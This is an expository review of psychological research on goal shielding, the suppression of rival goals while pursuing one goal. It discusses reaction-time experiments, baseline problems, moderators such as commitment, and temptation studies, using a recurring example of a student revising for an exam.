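# Goal Shielding: How Pursuing One Goal Suppresses Its Rivals

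## Goals as a network of competing and supporting aims

Goal shielding is the suppression of competing goals or distractions while a person pursues one goal. Psychologists infer it mainly from reaction times. People who have a goal in mind and feel committed to it take slightly longer to recognise words connected with their other goals. The usual explanation is that the active goal suppresses the others and so continues to control behaviour. People typically list between 10 and 15 current goals when researchers ask for them, according to *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017), a review of thirty years of work on goal conflict.

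Suppose a student sits down to revise for Monday's exam, and a friend messages to invite her to a party that evening. Most psychologists now define a goal as a mental representation of an end state a person wants to reach. Passing the exam is the student's focal goal, the one that is active and guiding her behaviour. Seeing her friends is an alternative goal, or rival, because she holds it too and it could pull her away from her desk. The message raises the rival's accessibility, so thoughts of the party come to mind more readily. Her commitment is how determined she is to pass. If shielding occurs, turning back to her notes makes the party harder to bring to mind, and this effect should be stronger the more committed she is.

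Two goals can conflict only because a person has one Saturday evening for both. Gorges and Grund call this a resource conflict, which can be over time, energy or money. They distinguish it from an inherent conflict, in which the end states or the ways of reaching them are incompatible. A manager who wants to be friends with his staff and also has to appraise their work faces an inherent conflict, which more time would not resolve.

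### From will and tension to action control

Research on shielding assumes that goals are states inside the person, but psychologists have not always thought so. In *Motivation*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that for behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, food was the "goal" of an animal in a maze only because the investigator chose to describe its running by reference to food. In this sense of the word, the animal has no inner goal for another goal to suppress.

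German psychologists of the same period took mental processes more seriously. Köpetz (2007) traces the modern work back to Narziss Ach and Kurt Lewin in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, a doctoral dissertation on how people handle several goals at once. Ach held that an intention mentally links an anticipated situation to a concrete action, so that meeting the situation creates an urge to act, which he called a determining tendency. Lewin thought of a need or goal as a tension that lasts until the person satisfies it or gives it up, and he used this idea to explain why unfinished tasks stay on people's minds. He also argued that a strong goal changes how a person sees the whole situation, so that nearly every object in it seems relevant to the goal.

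Both ideas explain why a chosen goal persists, but they explain less well what happens to the goals not chosen. Neal Miller came closer to explaining this in 1944, when he analysed the choice between two equally attractive options. He proposed that once a person starts to move towards one option, the movement either strengthens the pull of that option or weakens the pull of the other. Which of these happens is still the main open question about goal shielding.

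In the 1980s, Julius Kuhl argued that people have to protect a current goal from its competitors to act on it at all. He called this protection action control and listed several strategies for it, including controlling one's attention, emotions and surroundings. A student who leaves her phone in another room, for example, is controlling her surroundings. Kuhl defined an intention as "an activated plan to which an actor committed herself or himself". Later experimenters set out to manipulate or measure these two conditions, activation and commitment.

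### Goal systems theory

Most of those experiments are based on goal systems theory, which Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002) set out in *A theory of goal-systems*. The theory starts from the premise that goals are pieces of knowledge and follow the same rules as other knowledge. Memory links goals to one another and to means, the activities and objects that serve them, and activation spreads along these links. Bargh and colleagues describe a student who comes home on a Friday, walks past a picture of the father who had been her model for doing well at school, and takes out her notebook without thinking about it. The picture activates her goal of doing well at school, which in turn activates studying as a means to it.

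Links can also be inhibitory, so that activating one representation lowers the activation of another. Goals also share limited attention and effort, so the more one goal uses, the less is left for the others. Köpetz describes a study by Shah and Kruglanski in which participants expected to do two tasks and began with anagrams. While participants worked, the experimenters flashed either a phrase naming the second task or a control phrase, too briefly for anyone to notice. Participants shown the phrase for the second task persisted less with the anagrams, did worse at them, and reacted less strongly to news of success or failure. A competing goal can therefore interfere with the current one without replacing it.

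Köpetz's survey uses "resources" loosely to cover attention, effort and even blood glucose, but the theory needs only the claim that people cannot attend fully to everything at once. This looseness matters because the theory allows two ways for the exam goal to set back the party goal. An inhibitory link could suppress the party goal, or the exam goal could take up so much attention that little remains for anything else. McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Inhibition in goal systems*, observe that goal theorists had mostly relied on the distribution of resources, and they propose a different source of inhibition, the act of recalling one item from memory in preference to its competitors.

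Several means can serve one goal. The student can reread her notes, work through old papers or ask a classmate to test her, and if one fails, she can substitute another. One means can also serve several goals, which goal systems theorists call multifinality. If the friend is taking the same exam, revising together would serve both of the student's aims, though perhaps not as well as pursuing each separately would.

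*Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier findings that people judge such a compromise less effective for any one goal than a means that serves only that goal, as if serving more goals weakened its link to each. A mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth seems a poorer whitener than one that only whitens. Schumpe and colleagues argue that a means also seems more effective when it harms some other goal. They asked 96 people with tattoos how painful the tattooing had been and how well it had served their reasons for having it done, and the two ratings correlated at 0.42. People who have put up with pain have a motive to believe it was worth it, so this survey alone is weak evidence, but the paper also reports experiments that support the claim. If the effect is real, giving up the party could make revising seem more worthwhile to the student even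 if her mind had not suppressed the party.

Köpetz tested how a rival goal affects the choice of means. She approached 38 male students at lunchtime and asked half of them to list three things they still had to do that day, and the other half three things they had already done. All the students then picked the foods they wanted from a list of 20, half of which they could get quickly at the food court where they stood. Students who had listed finished tasks chose about as many quick foods as other foods (4.44 against 4.16 on average). Those who had listed unfinished tasks chose fewer foods overall and favoured the quick ones (3.57 against 1.57). The sample is small, but the result makes sense because students with other goals in mind would want a lunch that left time for those goals.

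In a later experiment, Köpetz found that strong commitment to eating inhibited the rival goal of dieting, and the range of acceptable foods widened again. So a person can deal with a rival goal in at least two ways, by finding a means that accommodates it or by inhibiting it, and strong commitment makes inhibition more likely.

### Rivals, helpers and substitutes

Whether a second goal competes with the first depends on how the two are linked. Getting a good night's sleep helps with passing the exam, while going to the party conflicts with it. Two goals can also be substitutable, meaning that they satisfy the same underlying need. *Comparison of Two Theory-Based, Fully Automated Telephone Interventions*, the protocol of a trial on keeping up a change of diet, gives the example of regular exercise and a healthy diet, which are both ways of achieving health. According to goal systems theory,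 people are more likely to pursue a goal that helps their other goals and less likely to keep up one that they see as redundant.

In *Forgetting all else*, the paper that introduced the main experiments on goal shielding, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) reported that people inhibited alternative goals more strongly when those goals served the same overarching purpose as the focal goal, and less strongly when they helped achieve the focal goal. A person who can get healthy by dieting has less reason to keep going to the gym, and in that sense dieting is a greater threat to the goal of going to the gym than an unrelated goal is.

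In goal systems theory, commitment to a goal depends on how much a person values it and how likely she thinks she is to attain it. Researchers have measured commitment by asking how important the goal is, by noting whether people make specific plans and how soon they start, and by timing how long they persist. An experimenter who measures commitment by persistence, and then concludes that committed people persist because they shield their goals, has assumed part of the conclusion. Asking people to rate the goal's importance beforehand avoids this problem.

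Commitment also depends on how people interpret what they have already done. Köpetz cites experiments by Fishbach and Dhar in which students thought about an academic success. When they took it as a sign of commitment to their studies, they wanted to do more academic work and cared less for leisure. When they took it as progress, the opposite happened. After three good hours of revision, our student could therefore stay at her desk if she sees them as a sign of commitment, or go to the party if she sees them as progress.

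### Measuring what comes to mind

People cannot report differences in accessibility that amount to a few hundredths of a second, so researchers time their responses instead. The standard tool is the lexical decision task, in which a participant sees a string of letters, called the target, and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. Just before the target appears, the participant sees a prime, a word meant to activate some idea. If the prime makes the target more accessible, the participant recognises it faster.

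Goal researchers adapt the task by choosing primes and targets that represent goals. In *Sweet lies*, a study of food choice among weight-concerned women, each trial began with a cross for one second and a row of Xs for half a second. A prime such as "chocolate" then appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by more Xs for half a second and then the target, which stayed on the screen until the woman pressed a key. Some targets were diet words such as "slim", and the researchers compared how quickly each woman responded to them after food primes and after neutral primes. The difference indicated how closely the temptation and the diet were linked in her memory.

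Without the neutral prime, the results are very hard to interpret. Suppose our student takes 30 milliseconds longer to recognise "party" after the prime "exam" than after the prime "friend". "Exam" may have slowed her down, but it is just as possible that "friend" sped her up and "exam" had no effect.

In *Semantic priming and retrieval from lexical memory*, Neely (1976) showed how to separate two effects on word recognition: the speed-up from a related prime and the slowdown from an unrelated one. His 18 participants recognised a word 54 milliseconds faster after a related prime ("nurse" after "doctor") than after an unrelated one ("nurse" after "bread"). On other trials the prime was a row of Xs, which signalled that a target was coming without suggesting a particular word. Compared with this baseline, related primes sped recognition by 38 milliseconds and unrelated primes slowed it by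 16. The speed-up grew from 17 milliseconds when the target appeared about a third of a second after the prime's onset to 56 when it appeared after two seconds, while the slowdown stayed roughly constant.

Neely called the 16-millisecond slowing inhibition, but he meant only that responses were slower than the baseline. He thought people had begun to attend to words related to the prime and so had less capacity left for the target. This slowing can occur with words that are unrelated but not rivals, such as "bread" and "nurse". If any unrelated word can slow a response compared with a row of Xs, a study that compared a goal word with Xs could find apparent shielding where there was none. A control word that names no goal is the safer comparison, and Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski used control words as both primes and targets.

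Researchers who use the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed letters while ignoring what they spell, have the same difficulty. *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task* describes their unsettled dispute over baselines. People often name colours more slowly for neutral words than for rows of Xs, so some researchers conclude that using Xs as the baseline exaggerates interference and understates facilitation.

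### What goal shielding claims

The term "goal shielding" covers three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first, about accessibility, is that rival goals become harder to bring to mind while a person pursues the focal goal. Response times can test this claim fairly directly, given a good baseline.

A rival goal is inhibited if some process pushes its representation below its resting level of activation. A slow response does not establish this, because competition without inhibition would look much the same. The exam goal could win because it is highly active, even if the party goal is no less active than before. Researchers also disagree about the term. In *Whither Inhibition?*, Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) find so little agreement about what inhibition is that they suggest using the word only for an outcome people try to achieve, not for a mental process.

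Then there is the claim about benefit, that people pursue the focal goal better because its rivals have receded.

An experiment by Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, bears on all three claims. Students memorised the names of some fruits and animals and then did a lexical decision task. The experimenters told them to also press the space bar after judging any of three specified words, for instance "peach", "melon" or "mango". The other fruits served as distractors and the animals as controls, with the categories swapped for half the students. Students took an average of 698 milliseconds to recognise the distractors and 668 to recognise the controls, which supports the claim about accessibility, at least for distracting words rather than whole goals.

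Veling and van Knippenberg conclude that the students inhibited the distractors. They may be right, but hesitation could also explain the slower responses. A student who sees "grape" may pause to check whether it was on her list, which she wouldn't need to do for an animal name. That pause would slow her response without lowering the activation of "grape".

Students who slowed down more for distractors also pressed the space bar faster when they were supposed to (the partial correlation between slowing and time to press was −0.28). The authors call this evidence of a benefit preliminary, and a correlation of that size could reflect something else, such as how seriously each student took the instructions. Gorges and Grund also describe contrary research by Fries and colleagues in which an option that people had turned down still worsened their experience of the chosen task and their performance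 on it, although they never switched.

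## How activating one goal slows access to its rivals

The evidence that people shield whole goals, as well as short lists of words, starts with the six studies in *Forgetting all else*. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski conclude that when students had in mind a goal they were committed to, their other goals became less accessible. They also report that some people shield more than others, that some rival goals are suppressed more than others, and that shielding helps people reach the focal goal. The paper's abstract describes these effects but gives no sample sizes, reaction times or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large they were.

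Two doctoral dissertations give more detail on the method and reasoning. Köpetz, supervised by Kruglanski, explains how the team timed responses, and she used a similar procedure herself. Roman (2018), supervised by Shah, explains the moderators, the conditions that strengthen or weaken shielding, in *Interpersonal Protection*. Both worked close to the original research, so their accounts are useful for understanding what the team meant but are not independent assessments of it.

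### Timing access to a rival

Köpetz reports that participants in the lexical decision task took longer to recognise words for their alternative goals after a word for the focal goal than after a control word. The targets also included control words.

The control targets are there because a goal word might slow people down whatever comes next. Suppose our student takes 600 milliseconds to recognise "party" after "exam" and 570 after "table". She is 30 milliseconds slower, which looks like shielding. But suppose she is also 10 milliseconds slower to recognise "cloud" after "exam" than after "table", perhaps because the thought of the exam takes up some of her attention. Then only 20 of the 30 milliseconds have anything to do with the party being a rival. If T stands for the time she takes to recognise a target after a prime, the calculation is:

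Slowing specific to the rival = (T for "party" after "exam" − T for "party" after "table") − (T for "cloud" after "exam" − T for "cloud" after "table")

A positive result means that the goal word slowed access to the rival more than it slowed access to an ordinary word, but inhibition may not be the cause.

In Köpetz's second experiment, 104 students rated how important being healthy was to them, which made health the focal goal. They then went through a list of 30 healthy activities and picked the ones they did or planned to do. As they chose, words flashed up too briefly to read. For three groups, these words named an alternative goal: being in shape, doing well in school or drinking alcohol. A fourth group was shown neutral words. Other students had told Köpetz beforehand that being in shape shares many means with being healthy, doing well in school shares a few and drinking shares none.

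The students then did a lexical decision task. An X marked the centre of the screen for two seconds, then a prime appeared for 50 milliseconds between masks that hid it. The target appeared 750 milliseconds after the prime first did. Köpetz chose this fairly long gap to give any inhibition time to develop. The average response times for words naming each group's alternative goal were as follows.

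| Alternative goal | After a health word | After a neutral word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking alcohol | 572 ms | 552 ms | 20 ms slower |
| Doing well in school | 546 ms | 555 ms | 9 ms faster |
| Being in shape | 541 ms | 574 ms | 33 ms faster |

Only the slowing for alcohol was statistically reliable, and it was right at the conventional threshold (p = .05). That difference was 20 milliseconds, yet a difference of 33 milliseconds was not reliable. Köpetz tested transformed times and adjusted for each student's general speed, so the raw averages need not match the test results. Even so, little should be read into a gap of 20 or 30 milliseconds in a single group.

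Köpetz considered that students might be slow to recognise words like "alcohol" because they found them uncomfortable. Comparing the same words after two kinds of prime largely addresses this concern. She also concedes that drinking is a more concrete goal than the other two, and that some students may see it as a means of getting high. Drinking was the only rival that shared no means with health, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing no means from the effect of anything else specific to drinking.

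### Who shields most

Commitment is the most important moderator for the theory. A poster or passing remark can activate a goal, and if people shielded every activated goal, their surroundings would determine which goals they pursued. If shielding depends on commitment, a reminder of a goal they hardly care about should leave their other goals as accessible as before. Köpetz reports that in the original research, the more committed people were to the focal goal, the more they inhibited other goals.

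People who are more committed to a goal may differ in other ways too, so it is better to change commitment than only to measure it. Köpetz tried to do this in her third experiment, which tested whether strong commitment to eating inhibits the goal of dieting. At lunchtime, she showed psychology students either food words or neutral words, expecting the food words to make them hungrier and so more committed to eating. She then timed their responses to diet words, which were slower after food words. Because Köpetz chose which words the students saw, the result is better evidence that commitment causes shielding. But food words also bring eating to mind, so the experiment raised activation and commitment together, and either could have slowed the responses.

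According to Köpetz, Shah's team treated tenacity, the tendency to keep at a goal, as part of commitment. Tenacity may lead people to shield more, but the causation could also run the other way, because someone whose rival goals fade easily will find it easy to keep going and so will look tenacious.

The need for cognitive closure is the desire for a definite answer and a dislike of open questions. Roman reports that people with a strong need for closure shield more. A rival goal reopens the question of what to do next, so someone who dislikes open questions has an extra reason to put it out of mind. If this is right, the student who can't bear to leave her evening undecided should stop thinking about the party sooner than a friend who is just as keen to pass but doesn't mind leaving the evening open.

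The abstract also lists anxiety and depression as moderators but does not say whether either strengthens or weakens shielding. Roman suggests that anxiety should make people inhibit alternatives when they are pursuing an obligation, and that depression may do so when they are pursuing an ideal. A student who must pass to keep her scholarship has an obligation, while one who dreams of coming top has an ideal. People tend to feel anxious when they might fail in a duty and dejected when they fall short of a hope, so each mood could be a sign that a goal of that kind needs attention. Roman presents both links as expectations, so it is safer to treat them as theory than as measured effects. She adds that people shield obligations, and other goals aimed at avoiding bad outcomes, more than they shield aspirations.

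Moods and traits are harder to interpret than commitment because experimenters usually measure them rather than assign them. Anxious students, for instance, may shield more only because they are more committed to their exams. Each moderator also deserves less confidence than the basic effect, because only six studies covered the effect, its benefits and all seven moderators.

### Why substitutes recede and helpers do not

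How strongly people inhibit a rival goal depends on the goal as well as the person. They inhibit substitutes, which serve the same purpose as the active goal, more strongly. This is surprising at first, because goals with a common purpose seem compatible.

Suppose the student wants a good job after university. Passing the exam and finishing an internship application would both help her get one. In goal systems theory, thinking about the exam activates the idea of a good job, and activation can spread from there to the application. The exam has no such link to the party. Unless a friend messages her about the party, the application is more likely to come to mind while she revises, so keeping it out of mind takes more suppression.

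If she goes to the party, she loses an evening but needs to pass the exam as much as before. The application also takes time from revision, but if it wins her the internship, she has part of what she wanted the exam for and less reason to revise. Roman makes this point when she describes substitutes as redundant.

The student should therefore find the application harder to bring to mind than an unrelated goal she values just as much. This could hurt her if the revision goes badly, because she would then benefit from remembering another route to a good job.

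Some goals help the focal goal instead of competing with it. A good night's sleep makes the student more likely to pass, so suppressing the thought of an early night would not help her. The abstract reports that helpful goals are inhibited less, while Roman says that they do not induce shielding at all. Köpetz's results fit either version, because health words did not slow responses to being in shape, a goal that most people would expect to go along with health.

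The theory is hard to test because people can see the same two goals either as helping each other or as substitutes. Being in shape helps a person to be healthy, but she might also see fitness and health as two ways of feeling good about herself. In that case they are substitutes, and the theory predicts more slowing instead of less. Dieting and exercise are just as ambiguous, because losing weight makes running both easier and less necessary. A researcher who decides how the goals are related after seeing the reaction times can explain any result. An experiment tests the prediction only if participants say beforehand how they see the two goals, or if the experimenter tells them that one helps the other or makes it unnecessary.

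### Persistence, performance and interference from rivals

Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski also report that shielding had "beneficial consequences for goal pursuit and attainment". Roman specifies that it improved persistence and performance on the focal task. We would expect this if rival goals use up attention, since a student who isn't thinking about the party has more attention for her notes.

Commitment is again a confound, because a committed student shields more but would also work longer and do better even without suppressing rival goals. To show that shielding itself helps, an experimenter would have to change how strongly people shield while holding commitment constant, or at least compare equally committed people who shield to different degrees.

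Roman's description of shielding makes the two even harder to separate. She says that people who shield come to value the focal goal far more than its alternatives and become more committed to it. Commitment would then be both a cause and a result of shielding. A student who started the evening only moderately keen to revise could become keener as the party faded from her mind, which would make it fade further. Anyone who measured her commitment at the end of the evening would overestimate how committed she was at the start.

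A rival can also weaken the focal goal. In *Priming against your will*, Shah and Kruglanski (2002) studied what happens when something activates one goal while people are working on another. In the anagram experiment, which was part of this research, unseen reminders of a second task made people give up sooner on the first. Köpetz reports that across several studies, such reminders also reduced people's commitment to the focal goal and made it harder for them to find effective ways to reach it.

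These results don't contradict the shielding studies, but they show that shielding has limits. If an active goal reliably shut out its rivals, a phrase that nobody consciously saw should not have affected students' work on the anagrams. It may have done so because the experimenters activated the rival goal directly and repeatedly, and because the focal goal was to solve assigned puzzles. Few students are likely to be deeply committed to solving anagrams. Under the theory, shielding should be weak when commitment is low, so the same reminders should do less harm to a goal that people already had and cared about. An experiment could test this by varying both commitment to the focal goal and reminders of the rival.

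The harm does not require inhibition either. Köpetz attributes it to the alternative goal drawing attention away from the focal one, which could also explain some of the slowing in the shielding studies.

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated two well-known experiments that John Bargh's group had published in 2001. In the originals, people did better at a demanding mental task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain". Harris and her colleagues did not find the effect in either attempt. Their experiments involved no rival goals, so they did not test shielding directly. But the failures are a reason for caution about the anagram results, which also depend on a prime changing how well people perform. A lexical decision requires much less of the prime, which only has to affect how fast someone recognises a word less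 than a second later.

### People who bring goals to mind

Words that don't describe a goal can also activate it. Roman describes experiments that Shah published in 2003, in which priming participants with the names of people close to them, such as a parent or a good friend, activated goals they associated with those people. A student whose father cares about her marks might start thinking about doing well after seeing "father".

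The names appeared to shield these goals too. Participants recalled fewer alternative goals after seeing the name of someone connected with the focal goal, and they often felt more committed to that goal. The recall measure is useful because it doesn't depend on reaction times, and a drop in the number of goals recalled is easier to relate to daily life than a 20-millisecond delay. But recall is also less specific, because someone absorbed in one goal may put less effort into listing others.

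Thinking of a helpful person can instead reduce effort. Roman cites work by Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel in which people who thought about a partner who helped them with a goal put less effort into it, seemingly because they were relying on the partner to do some of the work. So when the student thinks of her father, she could return to her desk if she associates him with high expectations, but might relax if she associates him with help.

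Roman tried to separate these possibilities in four studies. She distinguished people who get someone started on a goal ("initiators") from people who keep alternatives away ("defenders"), and predicted that only defenders would shield the goal. In the first two studies, both online, participants with a health goal saw a mixture of words for healthy food, unhealthy food and clothes, and later tried to identify the ones they had seen. Those who had thought of a defender remembered more words relevant to the goal than irrelevant ones, and the control group did the opposite, but the result depended on how much self-control people generally had.

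The other two studies had similarly mixed results. In a laboratory taste test, thinking of a defender made participants who were good at holding back, one kind of self-control, feel more in control of themselves. But those who were good at keeping going resisted the unhealthy food less well. In a week-long study, participants who were good at holding back saw the temptation as less valuable after thinking of a defender than after thinking of an initiator. Several of these effects were only marginally significant. Shah's idea that other people can activate a goal is plausible, but Roman's results give only inconsistent support to the further idea that they hold off rival goals.

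### Shielding an intention that is minutes old

Students had been pursuing all the goals discussed so far, such as health, good marks and their parents' approval, for years, and had probably turned down many alternatives. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski explain shielding by this history. In their account, each time a person puts aside one goal in favour of another, she strengthens an inhibitory link between them, until just thinking of the focal goal inhibits the rival.

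Veling and van Knippenberg used an experiment with fruits and animals to test whether people would also shield an intention they had only just formed. Students recognised the distracting words 30 milliseconds more slowly than the controls. This average excludes two of the 73 students because they pressed the space bar on every trial.

The effect was small by the usual standards, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.20. Veling and van Knippenberg say they had done very little to produce it, since the students had only read an instruction to press a key after three words. Students' recognition times also varied much more for the distractors than for the controls (standard deviations of 178 and 113 milliseconds), so the average may come from some students slowing down a lot and others hardly at all.

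The students recognised the words they were waiting for no faster than the controls did (672 milliseconds against 668). This is unexpected, because an active intention ought to make the words connected with it more accessible. Veling and van Knippenberg suggest that the students had memorised all the words so recently that none could become more accessible, so the task could detect only slowing. If they are right, this result cannot rule out the possibility that the distractors slowed only because the intended words had become stronger competitors. Stronger competitors might have been recognised faster, but the task could not have shown this.

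In everyday life distractions are often rare and unexpected, so the researchers made the second experiment less predictable. They used data from 53 students, who memorised ten fruits and ten animals and had to respond to five of them. Each of the five words appeared only once in 92 trials, whereas in the first experiment each had appeared four times in 106. Students now took an average of 890 milliseconds to recognise the distractors, 839 for the intended words and 811 for the controls. The gap between distractors and controls grew to 79 milliseconds, but responses were also more variable, so the effect size rose only to 0.30.

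The link between slowing and faster presses of the space bar was almost as strong as in the first experiment, with a partial correlation of −0.27 against −0.28, but this time it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). A correlation of this size accounts for 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in how quickly students pressed the bar. Finding a similar correlation twice makes it less likely to be due to chance, but doesn't show what causes it.

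Veling and van Knippenberg also considered whether two known memory effects could explain the slowing. When people see part of a list they have studied, they often recall the rest less well, but this usually stops once that part is out of sight, and the students saw the instruction before the task began. Retrieving some items from memory can also make related items harder to retrieve, but just reading them does not, and the students only read the words they responded to. This second argument is weaker than the first, because a student who kept repeating "peach, melon, mango" to herself to remember them would have been retrieving those words, even if the experimenters had not asked her to.

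Their main argument is that people have few enough goals to learn which ones get in each other's way, but far more intentions. Fifteen current goals form 105 pairs, and over the years a person will have had to choose between the two goals in many of those pairs. There are 252 ways to pick five fruits out of ten, and each leaves a different set of fruits to ignore. Nobody has had years of practice at suppressing "grape" in order to press a space bar after "orange". If the students did inhibit "grape", the cause must have been something other than a learned link between that intention and that word.

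Veling and van Knippenberg propose a more flexible mechanism, in which people inhibit whatever interferes with their present intention, and the more it interferes, the more they inhibit it. "Grape" interferes because it is closely related to "orange" in memory and comes to mind with it. An animal is less closely related, so people don't need to inhibit it. They believe this mechanism works alongside learned links, which help people choose between goals, and that it helps people carry out the goal they have chosen.

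The argument is convincing about intentions, provided that the slower responses do reflect inhibition. It is weaker support for the claim that goals also need learned links. A mechanism that responds to interference could also explain why access slows more for substitutes than for unrelated goals, since substitutes are more likely to come to mind, and why it slows little for goals that help the active one, since they don't interfere. If learned links also matter, a person should shield an old goal from a familiar rival more than a new goal from a rival that interferes just as much.

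Veling and van Knippenberg suggest that if the same distraction keeps interfering with the same intention, repeatedly inhibiting the distraction may eventually form a link between the two. A student who has turned down parties before exams for three years should then be slower to recognise the word "party" after "exam" than an equally committed first-year, and the link could remain after the exams are over.

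## How temptation and conflict trigger shielding, and what it costs

If turning down parties before exams links the two in the student's memory, the link could work in two directions. Thinking about the exam could make the party harder to bring to mind, and hearing about a party could remind her of the exam. The second effect might help her more, because her goal most needs protection when an invitation arrives. Fishbach, Friedman and Kruglanski looked for both effects in *Leading Us Not Unto Temptation* (2003).

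### Temptations that bring the goal to mind

In their account, any goal can become a temptation when its immediate appeal interferes with a more important one. Seeing friends, for example, is a temptation the night before an exam but not the night after. People therefore have to learn which activities threaten which goals.

Fishbach and her colleagues timed how quickly people recognised words after a prime, much as in the shielding experiments. Seeing a word for a temptation made the goal it threatened more accessible, while seeing a word for the goal made the temptation less accessible. So our student should recognise "exam" faster after seeing "party", but "party" more slowly after seeing "exam".

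Ordinary association cannot explain this pattern. If the two ideas were linked only because she often thinks of them together, each word should speed up recognition of the other. If each goal simply inhibited the other, both words should slow recognition down. Instead, both effects favour the more important goal, because "party" makes the exam more accessible while the exam makes the party less accessible. Only the second effect is shielding in the usual sense, since the first need not involve any suppression of the party.

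The effect depended on how important the goal was to people and how well they had resisted the temptation in the past. The role of importance is unsurprising, since importance is close to commitment. Past success, like tenacity, could be a cause or a result of the effect. People who often resisted may have practised thinking of the goal when tempted until it became automatic, or they may have resisted because the goal already came to mind easily. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to train some people to think of the goal when tempted and see whether they then resisted better.

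A temptation doesn't always help the rival goal in this way. *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments*, an article in In-Mind, reports that the smell of pizza inhibits the goal of dieting in many dieters, and uses Fishbach's theory to explain why others succeed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Want To Resist Temptation?* describes research in which Loran Nordgren and Eileen Chou tried to reconcile similarly contradictory findings about how temptation affects thinking. They concluded that the effect depends on a person's bodily state. Someone who is calm uses her thinking to protect the long-term goal, while someone already in the grip of a craving uses it to find reasons for giving in, which is why the article advises against stopping to think. If they are right, an invitation might strengthen the student's resolve while she is working calmly but weaken it once she is longing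 to go out.

### Liking, approaching and avoiding

A goal can also change how much people like things. Ferguson and Bargh (2004), in *Liking Is for Doing*, measured liking without asking participants about it. In this kind of task, the name of an object appears briefly, and the participant then judges whether an adjective is good or bad. If the name speeds up judgements of good adjectives, the researchers infer that the participant likes the object. Thirsty people evaluated drinks more positively than people who had just drunk something. Their general opinion of water had presumably not changed, so the difference reflected their need at that moment.

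This result concerns things that serve the active goal. For changes in liking to shield that goal, people would also have to like things that serve a rival goal less. The student would be more likely to stay at her desk if she came to like her notes more or the party less, but only liking the party less would count as suppressing the rival goal.

In the five studies of *Self-control in action*, Fishbach and Shah (2006) timed people as they pushed or pulled a lever in response to words for goals and temptations, such as studying and partying. People were faster to push the lever away for temptations, a simple form of avoidance, and faster to pull it closer for goals, a simple form of approach. The pattern also varied with how much the goals and temptations conflicted.

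Unlike the lexical decision task, the lever task can help separate avoidance from slow recognition. If the student were merely slow to recognise "party", she would be slower both to push and to pull the lever. A difference between the two movements suggests that she tends to avoid parties as well as having some difficulty thinking of them. It doesn't show that she would avoid a real party, because pushing a lever doesn't require her to give anything up or turn down a drink.

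Most of these studies measure people after the goals are already in conflict, so they cannot show how an evaluation changed. Werner's doctoral dissertation at Jena, *On the temporal dynamics of implicit self-regulation*, reports two experiments that measured evaluations before and after a second goal appeared. (This Werner is not the co-author of *Whither Inhibition?*) People's automatic likes and dislikes shifted to favour the goal they were pursuing, an effect Werner calls evaluative goal shielding. The shift was larger when the two goals conflicted strongly.

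The earlier measurement addresses the objection that people who shield may have preferred the focal goal all along. The comparison between strong and weak conflict addresses the objection that a second goal might change people's evaluations simply by dividing their attention. A second goal that hardly conflicts with the first would also divide attention, so more shielding under strong conflict suggests that the conflict itself matters. This agrees with Veling and van Knippenberg's proposal that people inhibit a distraction in proportion to how much it interferes.

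A person's reason for pursuing a goal may also matter. In *Saying "no" to temptation* (2015), Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues studied "want-to" motivation, or pursuing a goal because one wants to rather than because one feels obliged. They measured people's automatic preferences for things that would disrupt the goal and asked them to report temptations and obstacles. Want-to motivation helped people by weakening temptations, not by increasing effortful self-control.

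This is in tension with Roman's claim that people shield obligations more than aspirations. Obligations and aspirations can overlap, since a student may have a duty to pass an exam and also want to. But suppose she doesn't want to pass and is revising only for her parents' sake. On Roman's account, she should shield the exam well. Milyavskaya and colleagues' findings suggest that the party would tempt her more than it would tempt a classmate who enjoys the subject. Both could be true if obligation makes rival goals harder to bring to mind but no less attractive once recalled. To test this, an experiment would have to measure the accessibility and liking of rival goals in the same people.

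### Seeing a conflict

The student can have the exam in mind and still decide that a party would do her good, because an evening off might leave her fresher for Sunday's revision. Vogt, Bajandouh and Butler (2025) argue in *Seeing conflict* that activating an important goal is not enough to turn people away from a temptation, and that people must also see the temptation as harmful to the goal.

Vogt and colleagues tested this on visual attention, which people direct very quickly and find hard to control. Fifty students at the University of Chicago saw two pictures side by side for half a second. One showed study materials, such as an open textbook, and the other showed a leisure activity, such as YouTube. A black square then replaced one of the pictures, and the students pressed a key to show which side it was on. People respond faster when a target appears where they are already attending.

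The students took an average of 404 milliseconds to respond when the square replaced the leisure picture and 390 when it replaced the study picture. So they were paying less attention to leisure than to study, even though they said leisure was what tempted them. The result also held for Facebook alone, which they had rated the strongest temptation.

With two neutral pictures, such as tools or furniture, they took 391 milliseconds. Because of the baseline problem, these averages have two possible explanations, and Vogt and colleagues leave open which is right. Leisure pictures may have driven attention away while study pictures did nothing to attract it. Or attention may have moved away from leisure and towards study equally, if every trial with a leisure or study picture was about 6 milliseconds slower because web pages and textbooks take longer to process than a picture of a chair.

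The students who planned more hours of leisure for the following weekend paid relatively more attention to the leisure pictures (a correlation of 0.32). Vogt and colleagues expected this, because someone who intends to relax soon has less reason to see YouTube as a threat. These students may also just like YouTube more. The number of hours students planned to study made no reliable difference.

In their next study, Vogt and colleagues varied whether students saw a conflict between Facebook and their studies. Half of the 100 students, all at the University of Reading, answered questions about how Facebook distracted them. The other half answered questions about how it gave them new energy and put them in touch with people who could help. Both groups therefore had the goal of studying in mind. On a scale from 1 to 7, the distraction group rated Facebook's usefulness for their studies at 1.9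 on average, and the help group rated it at 3.4.

The word "Facebook" or a meaningless string of letters then appeared on one side of the screen for a quarter of a second, followed by a pair of dots that the students had to classify. Those who had thought about distraction shifted their attention away from "Facebook" compared with the letters. The shift was probably between 1 and 32 milliseconds (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so its size is very uncertain. Those who had thought about help showed no reliable shift either way, and the difference between the groups was statistically reliable.

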